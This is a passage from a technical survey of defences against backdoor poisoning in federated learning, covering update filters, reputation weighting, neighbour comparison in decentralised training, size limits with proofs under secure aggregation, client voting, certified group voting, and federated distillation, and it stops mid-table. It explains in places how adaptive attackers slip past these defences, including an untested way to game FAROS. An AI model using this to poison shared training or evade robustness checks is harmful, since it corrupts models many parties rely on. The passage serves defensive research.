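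Hu and colleagues tested FAROS on CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits with 200 clients, selecting 20 at random each round. They assume most selected clients are honest, but do not state what share was malicious, referring instead to the settings of Scope, an earlier defence. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Dataset and attack | Plain averaging | Multi-Krum | Scope | FAROS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
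| CIFAR-10, model replacement | 65.2 | 2.9 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| CIFAR-10, constrain-and-scale | 13.9 | 26.8 | 4.6 | 3.4 |
| CIFAR-10, edge-case with projection | 63.7 | 56.7 | 5.1 | 2.7 |
| Digits, model replacement | 95.7 | 35.9 | 5.7 | 1.8 |
| Digits, constrain-and-scale | 53.2 | 14.2 | 4.8 | 2.2 |
| Digits, edge-case with projection | 88.4 | 30.0 | 16.1 | 3.8 |

FAROS had the lowest rate in every row, and its clean accuracy was within 2.3 percentage points of plain averaging. However, its advantage over Scope is often small, and the paper's figures conflict. For the edge-case attack, the rates given for FAROS in the text are 4.7% on CIFAR-10 and 5.8% on digits, both 2 points higher than in the table. In a separate test of its two components, each alone did worse than Scope against this attack, but the two together did better.

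Hu and colleagues don't report how many honest clients FAROS rejected, so nobody can compare it with FedSurrogate on that measure. FAROS accepts a fixed number of clients each round, so it must reject honest ones whenever a round has more honest clients than that, even if nobody is attacking.

### Reducing weights over several rounds

A server can gradually reduce a suspicious client's weight instead of rejecting its update at once, as Wehbi and colleagues do in FedBBA. The server looks for directions in which a few updates differ strongly from the rest. It sets each client's weight using this result and the client's reputation, which depends on its past behaviour and how much its gradients vary. On German and Belgian traffic signs, FedBBA reduced attack success to between about 1% and 11%, while two earlier defences left rates of 23% to 76%.

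Evidence from several rounds can clear a client that looked odd once by chance. It helps less when an honest client's data are always unusual, because that client may look suspicious every time. Reputation also requires the server to recognise returning clients, which works for hospitals but usually not for phones in a large cross-device system.

### Attackers who know the rule

An attacker who knows how the server filters updates can train its own update to pass, as constrain-and-scale does. Abacha and colleagues tested FedSurrogate against two such attacks of their own design. In one, malicious clients also trained a clean model and penalised the backdoored update for differing in direction from the clean one. In the other, malicious clients put the backdoor into only a few layers. The researchers also tested FedSurrogate against the published attack on backdoor-critical layers.

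FedSurrogate kept attack success below 2.6% in all these tests, which covered CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. It struggled most with the attack on critical layers. Against that attack on CIFAR-10, it caught 95.5% of attackers but flagged 16.4% of honest clients, well above the 10% the paper claims for its main experiments.

These results are encouraging but limited. Abacha and colleagues don't report how well the adapted attacks worked without a defence, so some may have failed because disguising the backdoor also weakened it. The attackers also didn't directly optimise their scores over several rounds. The strongest test would come from independent researchers with an incentive to break the defence.

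FedSurrogate's effectiveness also depends on the share of malicious clients. On CIFAR-10, attack success stayed below 1.6% with up to 35% of clients malicious, then rose to 15.3% at 40% and 74.9% at 45%. The need for a trusted majority helps explain this sudden failure. With nine attackers among 20 clients, a trusted group of at least 11 can exclude every attacker only if it contains all 11 honest clients, so a clean majority is impossible if even one honest client is left out because its data is unusual.

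Hu and colleagues designed FAROS for attackers who change how well they disguise their updates, but an attacker with several clients might exploit the way FAROS adjusts its amplification. A few clients could send erratic updates, which would increase the measured variation and make the server reduce the amplification. The attacker's other clients could then send better-disguised updates. Hu and colleagues did not test this strategy.

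### Who bears the cost of false positives?

The clients that a filter wrongly rejects are likely to be those whose data differ most from everyone else's. *RAB²-DEF* (Rodríguez-Barroso, Luzón and Herrera, 2024) compared how such clients fare under DDaBA, an earlier filter based on accuracy, and under a new filter that examines which pixels influence each client's predictions on images held by the server. Models with a backdoor should rely on different pixels from honest models, even if the honest clients have skewed data.

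During a backdoor attack on CIFAR-10, the accuracy filter rejected an average of 1.7 honest clients with skewed data per round, compared with 0.3 for the pixel-based filter. The attack's success rate was 28.9% with the accuracy filter and 0.9% with the pixel-based filter. Since a backdoored model can be accurate on clean images, checking accuracy alone identifies clients with poor data more readily than attackers.

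Clients with skewed data averaged 70.1% accuracy with the accuracy filter and 85.2% with the new one. This difference probably overstates the loss in an ordinary system, because Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues evaluated each rejected client on the model it had trained alone. Federated averaging would normally still send that client the next global model, so the client would lose its influence on the shared model but still benefit from other clients' training.

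If a defence rejects updates from a hospital with unusual patients, the hospital might receive a model that has never learned from those patients. Overall accuracy could remain high, because they make up few of the test cases. Rejecting such clients can also help an attacker who uses an edge-case backdoor, since honest clients with correctly labelled examples of the rare input are the most likely to correct the backdoor.

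False positives matter even more when attackers are rare. Suppose 0.1% of clients are malicious, the server selects 100 per round, and the filter wrongly rejects 9% of honest clients. The filter would reject about nine honest clients per round, but an attacker would appear in only about one round in ten, so the server would exclude roughly 90 honest clients for every attacker it caught. A filter that performs well when a fifth of the clients are malicious may be a poor choice for a large network of phones.

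### Detection without a server

In decentralised learning, each participant, or node, exchanges models directly with a few neighbours and averages what it receives. No server sees all the updates, so each node has to judge its neighbours from a small sample. *Your Neighbors Know* (Biswas, Boutet and colleagues, 2026) found that one attacker in a 16-node network could backdoor the honest nodes' CIFAR-10 models with an average success rate above 60%, and above 80% for the attacker's direct neighbours.

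Their defence, Argus, lets neighbours compare what they find.

1. A node receives a neighbour's model and searches for a small patch that makes the model give one particular answer, much as Neural Cleanse does.
2. If it finds an effective patch, it asks the sender's other neighbours whether they have found one too.
3. It compares the shapes and positions of the patches, and rejects the model only if enough neighbours found a similar one.
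4. If a sender repeatedly fails this test, the node permanently stops using its models.

Two neighbours that inspect a backdoored model should both recover something close to the real trigger. If an honest model favours one class only because of its owner's data, the neighbours' searches depend on their own images and usually produce unrelated patterns. Comparing the recovered patterns can therefore distinguish a backdoor from unusual data, without requiring updates to resemble one another.

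Biswas and colleagues tested Argus with 16 nodes, each with three neighbours. Attackers who knew how the defence worked controlled two of the nodes and used the same trigger on both. The table gives average rates in percent for the honest nodes. The last column shows the accuracy with an ideal defence that is given a list of the malicious nodes.

| Dataset | Attack success, no defence | Multi-Krum | Argus | Clean accuracy, Argus | Clean accuracy, ideal defence |
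|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, very uneven data | 78.0 | 17.8 | 6.9 | 45.6 | 48.4 |
| CIFAR-10, moderately uneven data | 72.4 | 15.1 | 1.7 | 53.3 | 54.7 |
| Handwritten characters | 99.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 72.8 | 73.5 |
| TinyImageNet, 200 classes | 46.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 43.3 | 48.2 |

Without the comparison between neighbours, nodes stopped the backdoor but rejected 82% of all models when the CIFAR-10 data were very uneven. Comparison reduced this to 14%, close to the share the ideal defence rejected. It also recovered most of the 13 percentage points of accuracy lost when nodes detected backdoors separately.

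The attackers tried to protect each other by reporting that they had found nothing, and tried to frame honest nodes by reporting random patches. The framing was fairly weak because random patches rarely match the pattern another node has found. The attackers also ignored the honest models they received to preserve their backdoor. This made their models drift away from the others, which probably explains why Multi-Krum did so well on two of the datasets. An attacker who accepted some honest updates might be harder for a distance-based rule to find.

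Argus requires each node to have enough honest neighbours to confirm a finding, and it searches only for small patches. A semantic trigger, such as a car's racing stripe, has no single patch that the neighbours could recover and compare. Biswas and colleagues leave such triggers as an open problem.

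## Defences that work without seeing individual updates

Filters such as Krum and FLAME compare individual updates, but secure aggregation hides these from the server to protect clients' data. An operator who wants both privacy and protection from backdoors has to either restrict clients' updates without seeing them or work only with the combined model.

### What the server sees

Suppose clients A, B and C want to change a weight by 2, 3 and 40, and C is an attacker who has scaled its update. The pairwise masks, which cancel in the sum, are 31 for A and B, 58 for A and C, and 77 for B and C. All arithmetic wraps around at 100, so −95 becomes 5.

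| Client | True update | Masks | Value sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | +31, +58 | 91 |
| B | 3 | −31, +77 | 49 |
| C (attacker) | 40 | −58, −77 | 5 |
| Sum | 45 | 0 | 145, which wraps around to 45 |

The server recovers the correct total, but the attacker's value is the smallest of the three the server receives. If all three clients had sent an honest update of 15, with masks of 20, 56 and 54, the server would have received exactly the same values, so no filter can tell the two cases apart. The server can't clip the updates either, because changing a masked value would stop the masks from cancelling.

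The table lists the main ways around this problem. All of them also rely on the server to follow its own procedure.

| Method | What else it relies on | Main cost | Attack that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size limit with a little noise | Clients shrinking their own updates, unless they prove it | Some accuracy if the limit is tight | Slow attacks by clients that take part often |
| Proof of a size limit | Standard cryptographic assumptions | Computation on every client | The same slow attacks |
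| Client votes on the combined model | Enough honest voters with useful data | Downloading about 20 earlier models | Backdoors that barely change error rates |
| Votes among group models | Most groups having no attacker | Many models, each trained on less data | Attackers spread over many groups |
| Noise in the global model, with a certificate | Assumed limits on the attack | Accuracy, and many model copies per prediction | Larger triggers and repeated attacks |

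### Size limits and noise

Sun and colleagues tested limits on update size in their experiment with handwritten sevens. One of the 30 clients in every round was malicious and scaled its update by 30. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had a size below 2. With a limit of 3, the attacker could change its own model by only 0.1 before scaling. This limit stopped the attack with almost no effect on the main task, even though the attacker knew the limit and trained within it.

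A limit of 5 was too loose to stop the attack, but adding a little random noise to every weight weakened the backdoor further without much loss of accuracy. Sun and colleagues describe the noise level, 0.025, as a variance in the text but as a standard deviation in a figure. If it is a variance, the standard deviation is about six times larger than the figure states.

Clipping followed by noise is also the standard way to train with differential privacy, which limits how much any one client can affect the result. Let $M$ be the training procedure, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two sets of clients that differ in one member. For every set $S$ of possible models, differential privacy requires

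$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta.$$

If $S$ contains all the models with a certain backdoor, this also limits the attacker. Suppose the backdoor would appear by chance 1% of the time, $\varepsilon$ is 1 and $\delta$ is negligible. One malicious client can then raise the probability to at most 2.7%. But the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ applies once for each attacker, so with five attackers the limit exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. Sun and colleagues call their method "weak" differential privacy because a meaningful privacy guarantee usually requires much more noise than it adds.

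Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested their attack against training with participant-level differential privacy. The backdoor still worked if the attacker controlled at least 5% of a round's participants, or 50 out of 1,000. Clipping limits tight enough and noise strong enough to stop it also greatly reduced accuracy on the main task. Clipping weakened the attack more than noise did, because the backdoored model was unusually far from the global model.

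The right clipping limit depends heavily on the task. In *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020), a limit of 10 reduced a backdoor's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 90% to 26% without affecting accuracy. With the same limit on Reddit comments, three backdoors still worked about 60% to 70% of the time. Their success rates fell to between 43% and 55% when each client added enough noise to protect its data even from the server. On another task, this client-added noise lowered main-task accuracy to 62%, well below the accuracy with clipping and light noise.

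As of 2021, deployed applications used no such limits, according to Shejwalkar and colleagues.

### Which attacks get past a size limit?

Sun and colleagues found that limits on update size worked well, but the edge-case attacks in *Attack of the Tails* got past them. *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) attributes the difference to how common the attacker's target is in honest clients' data. It compares common targets, such as ordinary sevens, with rare ones, such as European-style sevens and Southwest Airlines planes.

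With limits of 4 for digits and 5 for CIFAR-10, one malicious client could no longer insert a backdoor for a common target in a single round. All three attacks tested failed, even though each was adapted to the limit. They included Neurotoxin and Anticipate, which simulates several future rounds of honest training to find an update that will survive them.

In a further experiment, one malicious client took part in every round. With a limit on update size, backdoors for common targets stayed below 10% success throughout training, but those for rare targets reached 50% after 75 rounds on digits and 500 rounds on CIFAR-10. Honest clients had little data to correct the errors on rare targets, so many small malicious updates could add up.

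Artificial triggers gave attackers a similar advantage because they turn common images into rare ones. When Lycklama and colleagues added a pixel pattern to the common targets, the attack's success rose by more than 85% on digits and 25% on CIFAR-10. A size limit is therefore weak protection against an ordinary patch backdoor if the attacker can take part often enough.

More attackers per round also weaken the defence. For common digits, the attack's success rate was near zero when up to 6.6% of a round's clients were malicious, but it rose above 50% when 26.7% were. Lycklama and colleagues argue that to take part consistently in a large system, an attacker would need to control more than 1% of all clients, which could mean hundreds of thousands of devices. This argument is reassuring for systems of phones, but it doesn't apply to a small federation of hospitals.

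The limit is hard to choose because honest updates shrink as training converges. A limit that suits the early rounds later lets the attacker send overly large updates, while one that is too tight slows training. Lycklama and colleagues had clients report the sizes of their updates and set the limit at 1.5 times the median, which gave limits between 0.24 and 0.86 on digit data. The median remains reasonable as long as fewer than half the clients lie, and they consider the privacy loss from reporting a single size marginal.

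### Proving that an update is small enough

Under secure aggregation, a malicious client can ignore the limit. Sun and colleagues suggested that clients could prove they had respected it, but said that doing this efficiently was still an open problem. RoFL, built by Lycklama and colleagues, uses commitments for these proofs. A commitment hides a value from the server and prevents the client from changing it later.

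1. The client turns each weight change into a whole number $w$ and sends the commitment $(g^{w}h^{r},\,g^{r})$, where $g$ and $h$ are public and $r$ is the client's mask.
2. It attaches a zero-knowledge proof that $w$ lies within the permitted range, which reveals nothing else about $w$.
3. The server discards any client whose proof fails and flags it as corrupt.
4. The server multiplies the remaining commitments. Since $\prod g^{w_i}h^{r_i}=g^{\sum w_i}h^{\sum r_i}$, it can remove the combined mask and recover the sum of the updates.
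5. It uses the second part of each commitment to check that the masks add up correctly.

Recovering $w$ from $g^w$ is normally infeasible, but the server can do it in the fourth step because the sum is fairly small. The fifth step fixes a weakness in ordinary secure aggregation, where a malicious client can corrupt the total by using inconsistent masks. If the check fails, the server abandons the round, so an attacker could still waste time by causing failures.

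RoFL can limit each weight change separately or limit the size of the whole update. For the whole-update limit, the client also commits to the square of each change and proves that the sum of the squares is small enough. It must still prove that each change is small, because the arithmetic wraps around and the client could otherwise choose a large change whose square counts as small. If the arithmetic wraps around at 100, for example, a change of 10 has a square of 100, which counts as zero.

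On a cloud machine with 16 virtual processors, a client needed 5.5 seconds to produce a proof for 8,192 weights, and the server needed 0.57 seconds to check it. The time grows in proportion to the number of weights, so each client would need almost two hours per round for a model with 10 million weights. Lycklama and colleagues tested models with 19,000 to 818,000 weights.

When each weight has its own limit, the server can save work by waiting for the commitments and then checking only a random selection of weights. If 1% of the weights exceed the limit, checking 500 of them misses the violation only 0.7% of the time. But if only ten of a million weights exceed it, the same check misses the violation 99.5% of the time. Lycklama and colleagues think an attack that relied on so few weights would have to be extremely sophisticated.

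Clients' data stay private even if the server is malicious and colludes with some clients, but protection from backdoors requires the server to check the proofs honestly. The proofs also do not show what an update does, so slow attacks on rare inputs remain possible.

### Client votes on the combined model

*BaFFLe* leaves secure aggregation unchanged and has clients examine the aggregated model. It relies on backdoors having side effects that the attacker can't fully predict, because the attacker doesn't know the other clients' data.

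1. The server sends the new global model and about 20 recently accepted models to ten random clients.
2. For each class, a client measures how many of its own examples from that class the model misclassifies, and how many others it wrongly puts in that class.
3. The client calculates how these error rates changed between successive models and checks whether the latest change is an outlier.
4. If enough clients vote against the new model, the server discards it and returns to the previous one.

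This defence was tested on CIFAR-10 against model replacement by a single client, after training had stabilised. With a threshold of five votes, the clients caught every attack and rejected 2% to 3% of clean models. A server running the same check alone on its own data rejected 11% to 19% of clean models. A false alarm wastes one round of training, but the method doesn't single out clients with unusual data, as filters that inspect updates do.

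On handwritten characters, the method made no errors with the same settings. This is weaker evidence about backdoors, because the attacker in that test made the model misclassify an entire class, which is easy to notice. Even so, when the clients compared the new model with only about ten earlier ones, they missed every attack.

Attackers who knew the method trained their updates to pass the check on their own data. On CIFAR-10, voting by clients alone caught every such attack in two of three settings and missed 11% in the third. Adding the server's vote caught every attack in all three. Judging by the percentages, there were probably only about nine attacks per setting, so the true miss rate could be noticeably higher than zero.

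Malicious clients can also vote. *BaFFLe* estimates that its method tolerates three malicious voters out of ten if half of the honest voters fail to notice a backdoor. The seven honest voters would then cast three or four votes against a backdoored model. But a rejection threshold that low helps attackers who want to disrupt training, because with a threshold of four, three malicious voters need only one mistaken honest voter to reject a clean model.

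Each selected client has to download about 200 MB of earlier models, or about 20 MB with compression. The check is designed for semantic backdoors, and a pixel trigger that never appears in honest data may leave the error rates unchanged. The tests don't cover backdoors built from small updates over many rounds, whose effect in any one round might be too small to notice.

### Votes among separately trained models

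The server can limit how much of the system each client affects, without trying to detect an attack. FLCert divides clients into groups at random, trains a separate model in each group and has the models vote on every prediction. A malicious client can then corrupt only its own group's model.

Having models trained on separate groups of clients vote on each prediction allows a guarantee that holds for any attack, including model replacement. Suppose 15 of 20 models classify a sign as "stop", four as "speed limit" and one as "warning". Five attackers in five different groups could change the vote from 15–4 to 10–9 at most, so the prediction would remain correct. In general, if $\Delta(x)$ is the winning margin for the correct answer, reduced by one if the runner-up would win a tie, then $m$ malicious clients can't change the result when $\Delta(x)\ge 2m$. The share of test inputs that meet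 this condition is the certified accuracy.

*CARVY-FL* (Nakada, Nakamura and colleagues, 2026) tries to raise certified accuracy by forming more varied groups of clients. If clients have only a few classes each, a random group may have no examples of some classes, and its model will often vote wrongly. In CARVY-FL, each client first trains briefly and sends an update, which the server uses to estimate what kind of data the client has. The server then puts clients with different kinds of data into each group.

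The main test used handwritten digits and 100 clients, each with 50 training images from two of the ten digits. With 20 groups of five clients, CARVY-FL's certified accuracy stayed above 80% with up to five malicious clients, while random grouping reached that level with at most two. Without attackers, both methods were about 90% accurate. These figures are for clean images, so they don't directly bound the attack success rate on images with a trigger.

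Nakada and colleagues also ran a real backdoor attack on clients with 500 images each. With one to three malicious clients, the attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time against a single global model. With six or eight, it succeeded less often against CARVY-FL than against random grouping, but CARVY-FL sometimes did worse once attackers were in half of the groups.

CARVY-FL is only partly compatible with secure aggregation, because the server must read each client's first update to form the groups. This also weakens the guarantee, because the proof assumes that a malicious client affects only its own group, but a misleading first update could change how the server groups the honest clients. Random grouping based on client identity avoids both problems. Secure aggregation could then run inside each group, though a sum over five clients hides individual updates less well than a sum over thousands.

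Each client trains only one model, but every prediction requires running all 20. Using more groups would protect against more attackers but leave less data for each model. The guarantee depends on the number of attackers, not their share of clients, so tolerating 1,000 malicious phones would take at least 2,000 groups. The method therefore suits small federations better than large ones.

### A certificate for one global model

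*CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) provides a certificate that doesn't require separate groups. The server modifies only the combined model, so secure aggregation can stay in place.

1. After averaging the updates, the server shrinks the global model's weights if their overall size exceeds a limit $\rho$.
2. It adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every weight and sends the result to the clients for the next round.
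3. After the last round, it makes 1,000 noisy copies of the final model.
4. The copies vote on each prediction.

Noise hides small differences between models. If an attack moved the weights only slightly, the noisy copies of the attacked model behave much like those of a model trained without the attack, so a clear majority vote among them stays the same. The certificate gives a radius for each input. If the trigger in the attacker's training images is smaller than this radius, the trigger did not change the prediction.

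With one attacker and the settings used in the experiments, the formula simplifies to

$$\mathrm{RAD}\approx\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt2\,L\,w\gamma s\eta b}\sqrt{-\ln\left(1-(\sqrt{p_A}-\sqrt{p_B})^2\right)}.$$

Here $w$ is the attacker's weight in the average, $\gamma$ its scaling factor, $s$ its number of training steps, $\eta$ its learning rate and $b$ the poisoned share of each batch. $L$ measures how much a change in the data can change the gradient. $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the shares of noisy copies that vote for the winner and the runner-up.

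In the digit experiment, the attacker was one of 20 clients. It poisoned 5% of its images, took 30 training steps at a learning rate of 0.001, and scaled its update by 10. The noise was 0.01 and $L$ was about 4.1. If 70% of the copies vote for the winner and 10% for the runner-up, the radius is about 1.29. When pixel values run from 0 to 1, turning one black pixel white is a change of size 1 and turning two white is a change of size 1.41, so the certificate would cover a trigger of one such pixel but not two.

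Even this small guarantee holds only under strict conditions. The proof requires a convex loss, so Xie and colleagues tested only logistic regression, a model with a single layer. It also requires all attackers to attack in the same round, and only once. Their formula for $L$ assumes that poisoning leaves the labels unchanged, but the attackers in the experiments relabelled their images. A full certificate would need a value of $L$ that accounts for changed labels.

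The operator must also assume a maximum scaling factor, because secure aggregation hides the attacker's actual factor from the server. If the attacker scales by 100 instead of 10, the radius falls to 0.13.

More noise gives a larger radius but a less accurate model. *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023) tested the method against F3BA, a newer attack. Adding enough noise to stop the attack in most rounds reduced the global model's accuracy on the main task by nearly half.

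## Federated learning by exchanging predictions

Size limits, votes and added noise restrict what a malicious client can do with a model's weights. In federated distillation, clients send predictions instead of weights. Each client trains a model on its own data, runs it on a shared set of inputs, and sends the predictions to the server. The server combines them, and the clients or the server then train on the result, much as a student trains on a teacher's outputs.

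Exchanging predictions was originally meant to avoid problems with exchanging weights, not to improve security. *Federated Distillation* (Li, Gou and colleagues, 2024) explains that exchanging weights requires sending a lot of data when models are large, forces all clients to use the same model design and increases the risk of leaking private information. Predictions for 5,000 images in ten classes come to 50,000 numbers, whereas a ResNet-18 image classifier has about 11 million weights.

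### FedMD and its relatives

Li and Wang (2019) designed FedMD for hospitals and companies that want to build their own models and keep the designs secret.

1. Each participant trains its model on a large public dataset with labels, and then on its own small private dataset.
2. The server picks some of the public inputs (5,000 in the experiments), and each participant sends its model's class scores for them.
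3. The server averages the scores into a consensus.
4. Each participant downloads the consensus and trains its model to match it on the same inputs.
5. Each participant trains briefly on its private data again, and the process returns to the second step.

Li and Wang tested FedMD with ten participants, each with a different network. In one test, a participant whose only training examples of large carnivores were wolves had to classify lions as large carnivores too. Across the tests, collaboration raised accuracy by an average of 20%, to within a few percent of what the models would have reached if trained on everyone's private data.

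Other systems change who trains on the predictions. *On the Byzantine-Resilience of Distillation-Based Federated Learning* (Roux, Zimmer and Pokutta, 2024) studies a version in which the server sends its own model to the clients, which train it on their data and return only predictions. The server then trains on the average of these predictions. *Who to Trust?* (2025) describes a version of prediction exchange in which the shared inputs need no labels.

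Some methods use distillation but still collect model weights. *Robust Knowledge Distillation in Federated Learning* (Alharbi, Marcolino and colleagues, 2025) describes one called FedDF, in which the server receives the full models from all clients and distils them into a global model using unlabelled data.

| Method | What clients send | Who trains on the combined predictions | What a malicious client can write |
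|---|---|---|---|
| FedMD | Class scores | Every client | Class scores |
| Version studied by Roux and colleagues | Probabilities | Server | Probabilities |
| FedDF | Full models | Server | Weights |

### What one malicious client can do

Suppose ten clients classify a shared photograph of a stop sign. Nine are honest and give "stop" a logit of 6, "speed limit" 2 and "warning" 0, as in the earlier example. The tenth is controlled by an attacker who wants the answer to be "speed limit". The table shows the combined prediction, in percent.

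| What clients send | Malicious client's answer | Stop | Speed limit | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | Same as the others | 98.0 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Probabilities | 100% "speed limit" | 88.2 | 11.6 | 0.2 |
| Logits | 0, 100 and 0 | 0.2 | 99.8 | 0.0 |

If clients send probabilities, the attacker can at most claim complete certainty, and the combined answer is still "stop". If they send logits, the attacker can make one as large as it likes, so scaling works again. Probabilities are therefore safer. FedMD uses logits, but Li and Wang note that it could use probabilities instead and expect little effect on performance.

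The server must also enforce the limit. Under secure aggregation, it would see only the sum of the clients' predictions, so a malicious client could hide values far above 100%. Clients would then have to prove that they sent valid probabilities, much as they prove in RoFL that their updates are small.

Let $\alpha$ be the share of malicious clients, and let $Y_H$ and $Y_B$ be the average predictions of the honest and malicious clients for one input. The combined prediction is

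$$\bar Y=(1-\alpha)Y_H+\alpha Y_B,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \|\bar Y-Y_H\|=\alpha\,\|Y_B-Y_H\|\le\sqrt2\,\alpha.$$

The bound holds because two sets of probabilities can't be more than $\sqrt2$ apart. With one attacker in ten, the bound is 0.141, and the attacker in the example moves the average by 0.139. Roux and colleagues show that the error in the server's gradient is also at most proportional to $\alpha$, so training still ends near a solution that the honest predictions alone could have produced.

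Researchers compared federated learning by exchanging weights and by exchanging predictions, using 20 clients and the CINIC-10 dataset. When clients sent weights, training collapsed if 10% of them sent random noise. When clients sent predictions, accuracy fell only slightly even if 45% of them agreed on a random wrong label for each image. Both attacks were crude, all clients had data from the same distribution, and the experiment measured only general accuracy.

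The bound on the gradient applies to the shared inputs, whereas a backdoor acts on inputs with the trigger. If some shared photographs happen to contain the trigger, the attacker can label them "speed limit", but the models will then learn an answer that is still 88% "stop". More generally, if the honest clients' first choice leads the attacker's target by $m$, the attacker changes the combined answer only when

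$$m<\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

If one client in ten is an attacker, the attackers can overturn a lead of up to 11 percentage points. To overturn the 96-point lead in the example, attackers would need to make up 49% of the clients. They have the most influence over inputs that are hard for honest clients to classify. These inputs are more common with non-IID data because many clients have no training examples of some classes.

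If the shared inputs don't contain the trigger, the backdoor has to pass through small changes in the predictions for ordinary inputs, as it does with BackWeak. But a BackWeak student learns from only one teacher, while in a federation of ten clients, averaging shrinks one client's changes to a tenth of their size.

### Attacks that only lower accuracy

Most published attacks on federated distillation don't use a trigger. *Logits Poisoning Attack in Federated Distillation* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced one called FDLA. A malicious client gives its most likely class the lowest confidence value and gives every other class the next higher value. For the stop sign above, it would report 98% "speed limit", 1.8% "warning" and 0.2% "stop".

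FDLA was tested with 50 clients on two systems in which clients send predictions about their own images instead of shared ones. With 30% of clients malicious, it lowered one system's average accuracy on photographs of house numbers from 78.7% to 58.2%. Sending random numbers lowered it to 59.9%, so reordering the predictions lowered accuracy only slightly more.

FDLA may not have harmed honest clients at all, because the average accuracy seems to include the attackers' own models. If honest clients had lost no accuracy and the attackers' models had performed at chance on the ten digits, the average would have been 58.1%. The same calculation for CIFAR-10 gives 39.8%, close to the reported 39.6%.

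In a follow-up paper, *Peak-Controlled Logits Poisoning Attack in Federated Distillation*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured honest clients' accuracy separately and found that FDLA hardly affected it. Their new attack, PCFDLA, gives the second most likely class a chosen value $S$ and every other class $-S$. The attacker changes only what it sends, so its own model still learns correct answers. The table gives the honest clients' accuracy in percent for one of the two systems.

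| Dataset | No attack | FDLA, 30% malicious | PCFDLA, 10% | PCFDLA, 20% | PCFDLA, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 66.5 | 68.5 | 58.8 | 33.9 | 43.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 56.1 | 57.8 | 53.1 | 45.2 | 41.2 |
| CINIC-10 | 53.2 | 54.3 | 48.3 | 45.5 | 32.1 |

PCFDLA does real damage, but it relies on values that aren't valid probabilities, so a server could easily block it in this form by rejecting them. Both papers describe the exchanged values as softmax outputs, which can't be negative. The attack also grows stronger as $S$ increases, like a scaled update in ordinary federated learning.

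In *Logit Poisoning Attack in Distillation-based Federated Learning and its Countermeasures*, Yu, Zhu and Hu (2024) also combine reordering with scaling, and report that their attack substantially harms models trained on handwritten digits. Their defence estimates what honest clients would predict and gives less weight to clients whose predictions are far from that estimate.

None of these attacks creates a backdoor. In one PCFDLA test, the share of cat pictures that the models classified as deer rose from 10% to 21%. The errors occurred on ordinary pictures, so a developer could find them with a normal accuracy test.

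### A backdoor sent through predictions

*Distributed Backdoor Attack Against Knowledge Distillation-Based Federated Learning* (2026) presents FD-DBA as the first backdoor attack designed specifically for federated distillation. A malicious client first runs its own distillation to imitate how backdoor knowledge will pass to other models, a step that resembles the use of a surrogate student in ADBA and SCAR. The attacker then distributes optimised triggers among its clients, building on the idea behind DBA.

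The paper reports high attack success with little effect on clean accuracy, whether or not the clients have similar data and the same model design. It also reports that the attack still works against robust methods of combining predictions. These results suggest that limiting each prediction does not by itself prevent backdoors.

Optimised triggers also need testing on models trained without attackers. In the example with ten clients, a small group of attackers can barely change a confident consensus, so some of the attacks' success may come from triggers that fool clean models too.

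Earlier studies were more reassuring. Yu and colleagues report that Cronus, a system that combines predictions using a robust rule, resisted both targeted and untargeted poisoning in its developers' tests. Such attacks also had little effect on FedGEMS, another system based on distillation, when its developers tested it. But Yu and colleagues object that these attacks were designed to corrupt training data or weights, so they were poorly suited to a system that exchanges predictions.

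Roux and colleagues support this objection. They designed two attacks specifically for predictions. These attacks disrupted training more than earlier ones and defeated existing defences. They found a general way to make malicious predictions harder to detect. Their own defence, ExpGuard, evaluates clients on their behaviour in past rounds as well as the current one. All of this work concerns general accuracy, so it is indirect evidence about backdoors.

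### Distillation as a repair

Distillation can also help clean a model in ordinary federated learning, where clients send weights. Alharbi and colleagues developed a server-side defence called Robust Knowledge Distillation (RKD).

1. The server measures the cosine similarity between each client's model and the current global model.
2. It groups clients with similar scores and keeps the group whose models are most like the global model.
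3. It takes the median of each weight across that group and keeps only the models close to this median.
4. It averages the remaining models to form a new global model.
5. It trains the new model to match their combined predictions on unlabelled data.

Rejected clients don't receive the new model, which makes it harder for an attacker to adapt. Alharbi and colleagues tested RKD with 30 clients, of which 20%, 40% or 60% were malicious. The attacks included A3FL, DBA and a version of ADBA adapted to federated learning. The researchers report attack success rates below 17% and clean accuracy above 80%.

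Filtering provides most of this protection. When Alharbi and colleagues used distillation without the filters, the defence worked reasonably well with 20% of clients malicious but weakened sharply at 40%. When they used the filters without distillation, attack success stayed low but accuracy fell by about 20%. Distillation therefore mainly recovers the accuracy lost by combining a few models trained on different data.

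RKD can tolerate a malicious majority because it compares models with the global model instead of looking for the largest group. This works only while the global model is clean. If a backdoor got into the global model, malicious models might become the ones most similar to it, and the server would keep them.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MULTIKD*, rely on distillation without filtering out any clients. Their defence is for models that classify graphs, such as molecules represented as atoms joined by bonds. The trigger is typically a small group of connected nodes. After averaging the updates, the server uses every client's model as a teacher and the global model as the student. It trains the student on a small set of clean, labelled graphs with the loss

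$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}}+\tfrac12\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{att}}+\tfrac12\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rel}}.$$

The first term rewards correct labels. The second compares how strongly each layer of the student and teacher responds to each node, and the third compares how these patterns change from layer to layer. Malicious teachers should do little harm because a backdoored model mostly behaves normally on clean inputs.

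In *Fed-NAD* (Ma, Qi and colleagues, 2024), each honest client trains a private teacher on its own clean data, then uses Neural Attention Distillation to remove backdoors from the combined model before sharing it again. The experiments used ten clients, two of them malicious, and no central server.

The table gives results in percent, without and with each defence. The first five rows of graph results use NCI1, a set of chemical compounds, with evenly distributed data.

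| Defence and data | Attack | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
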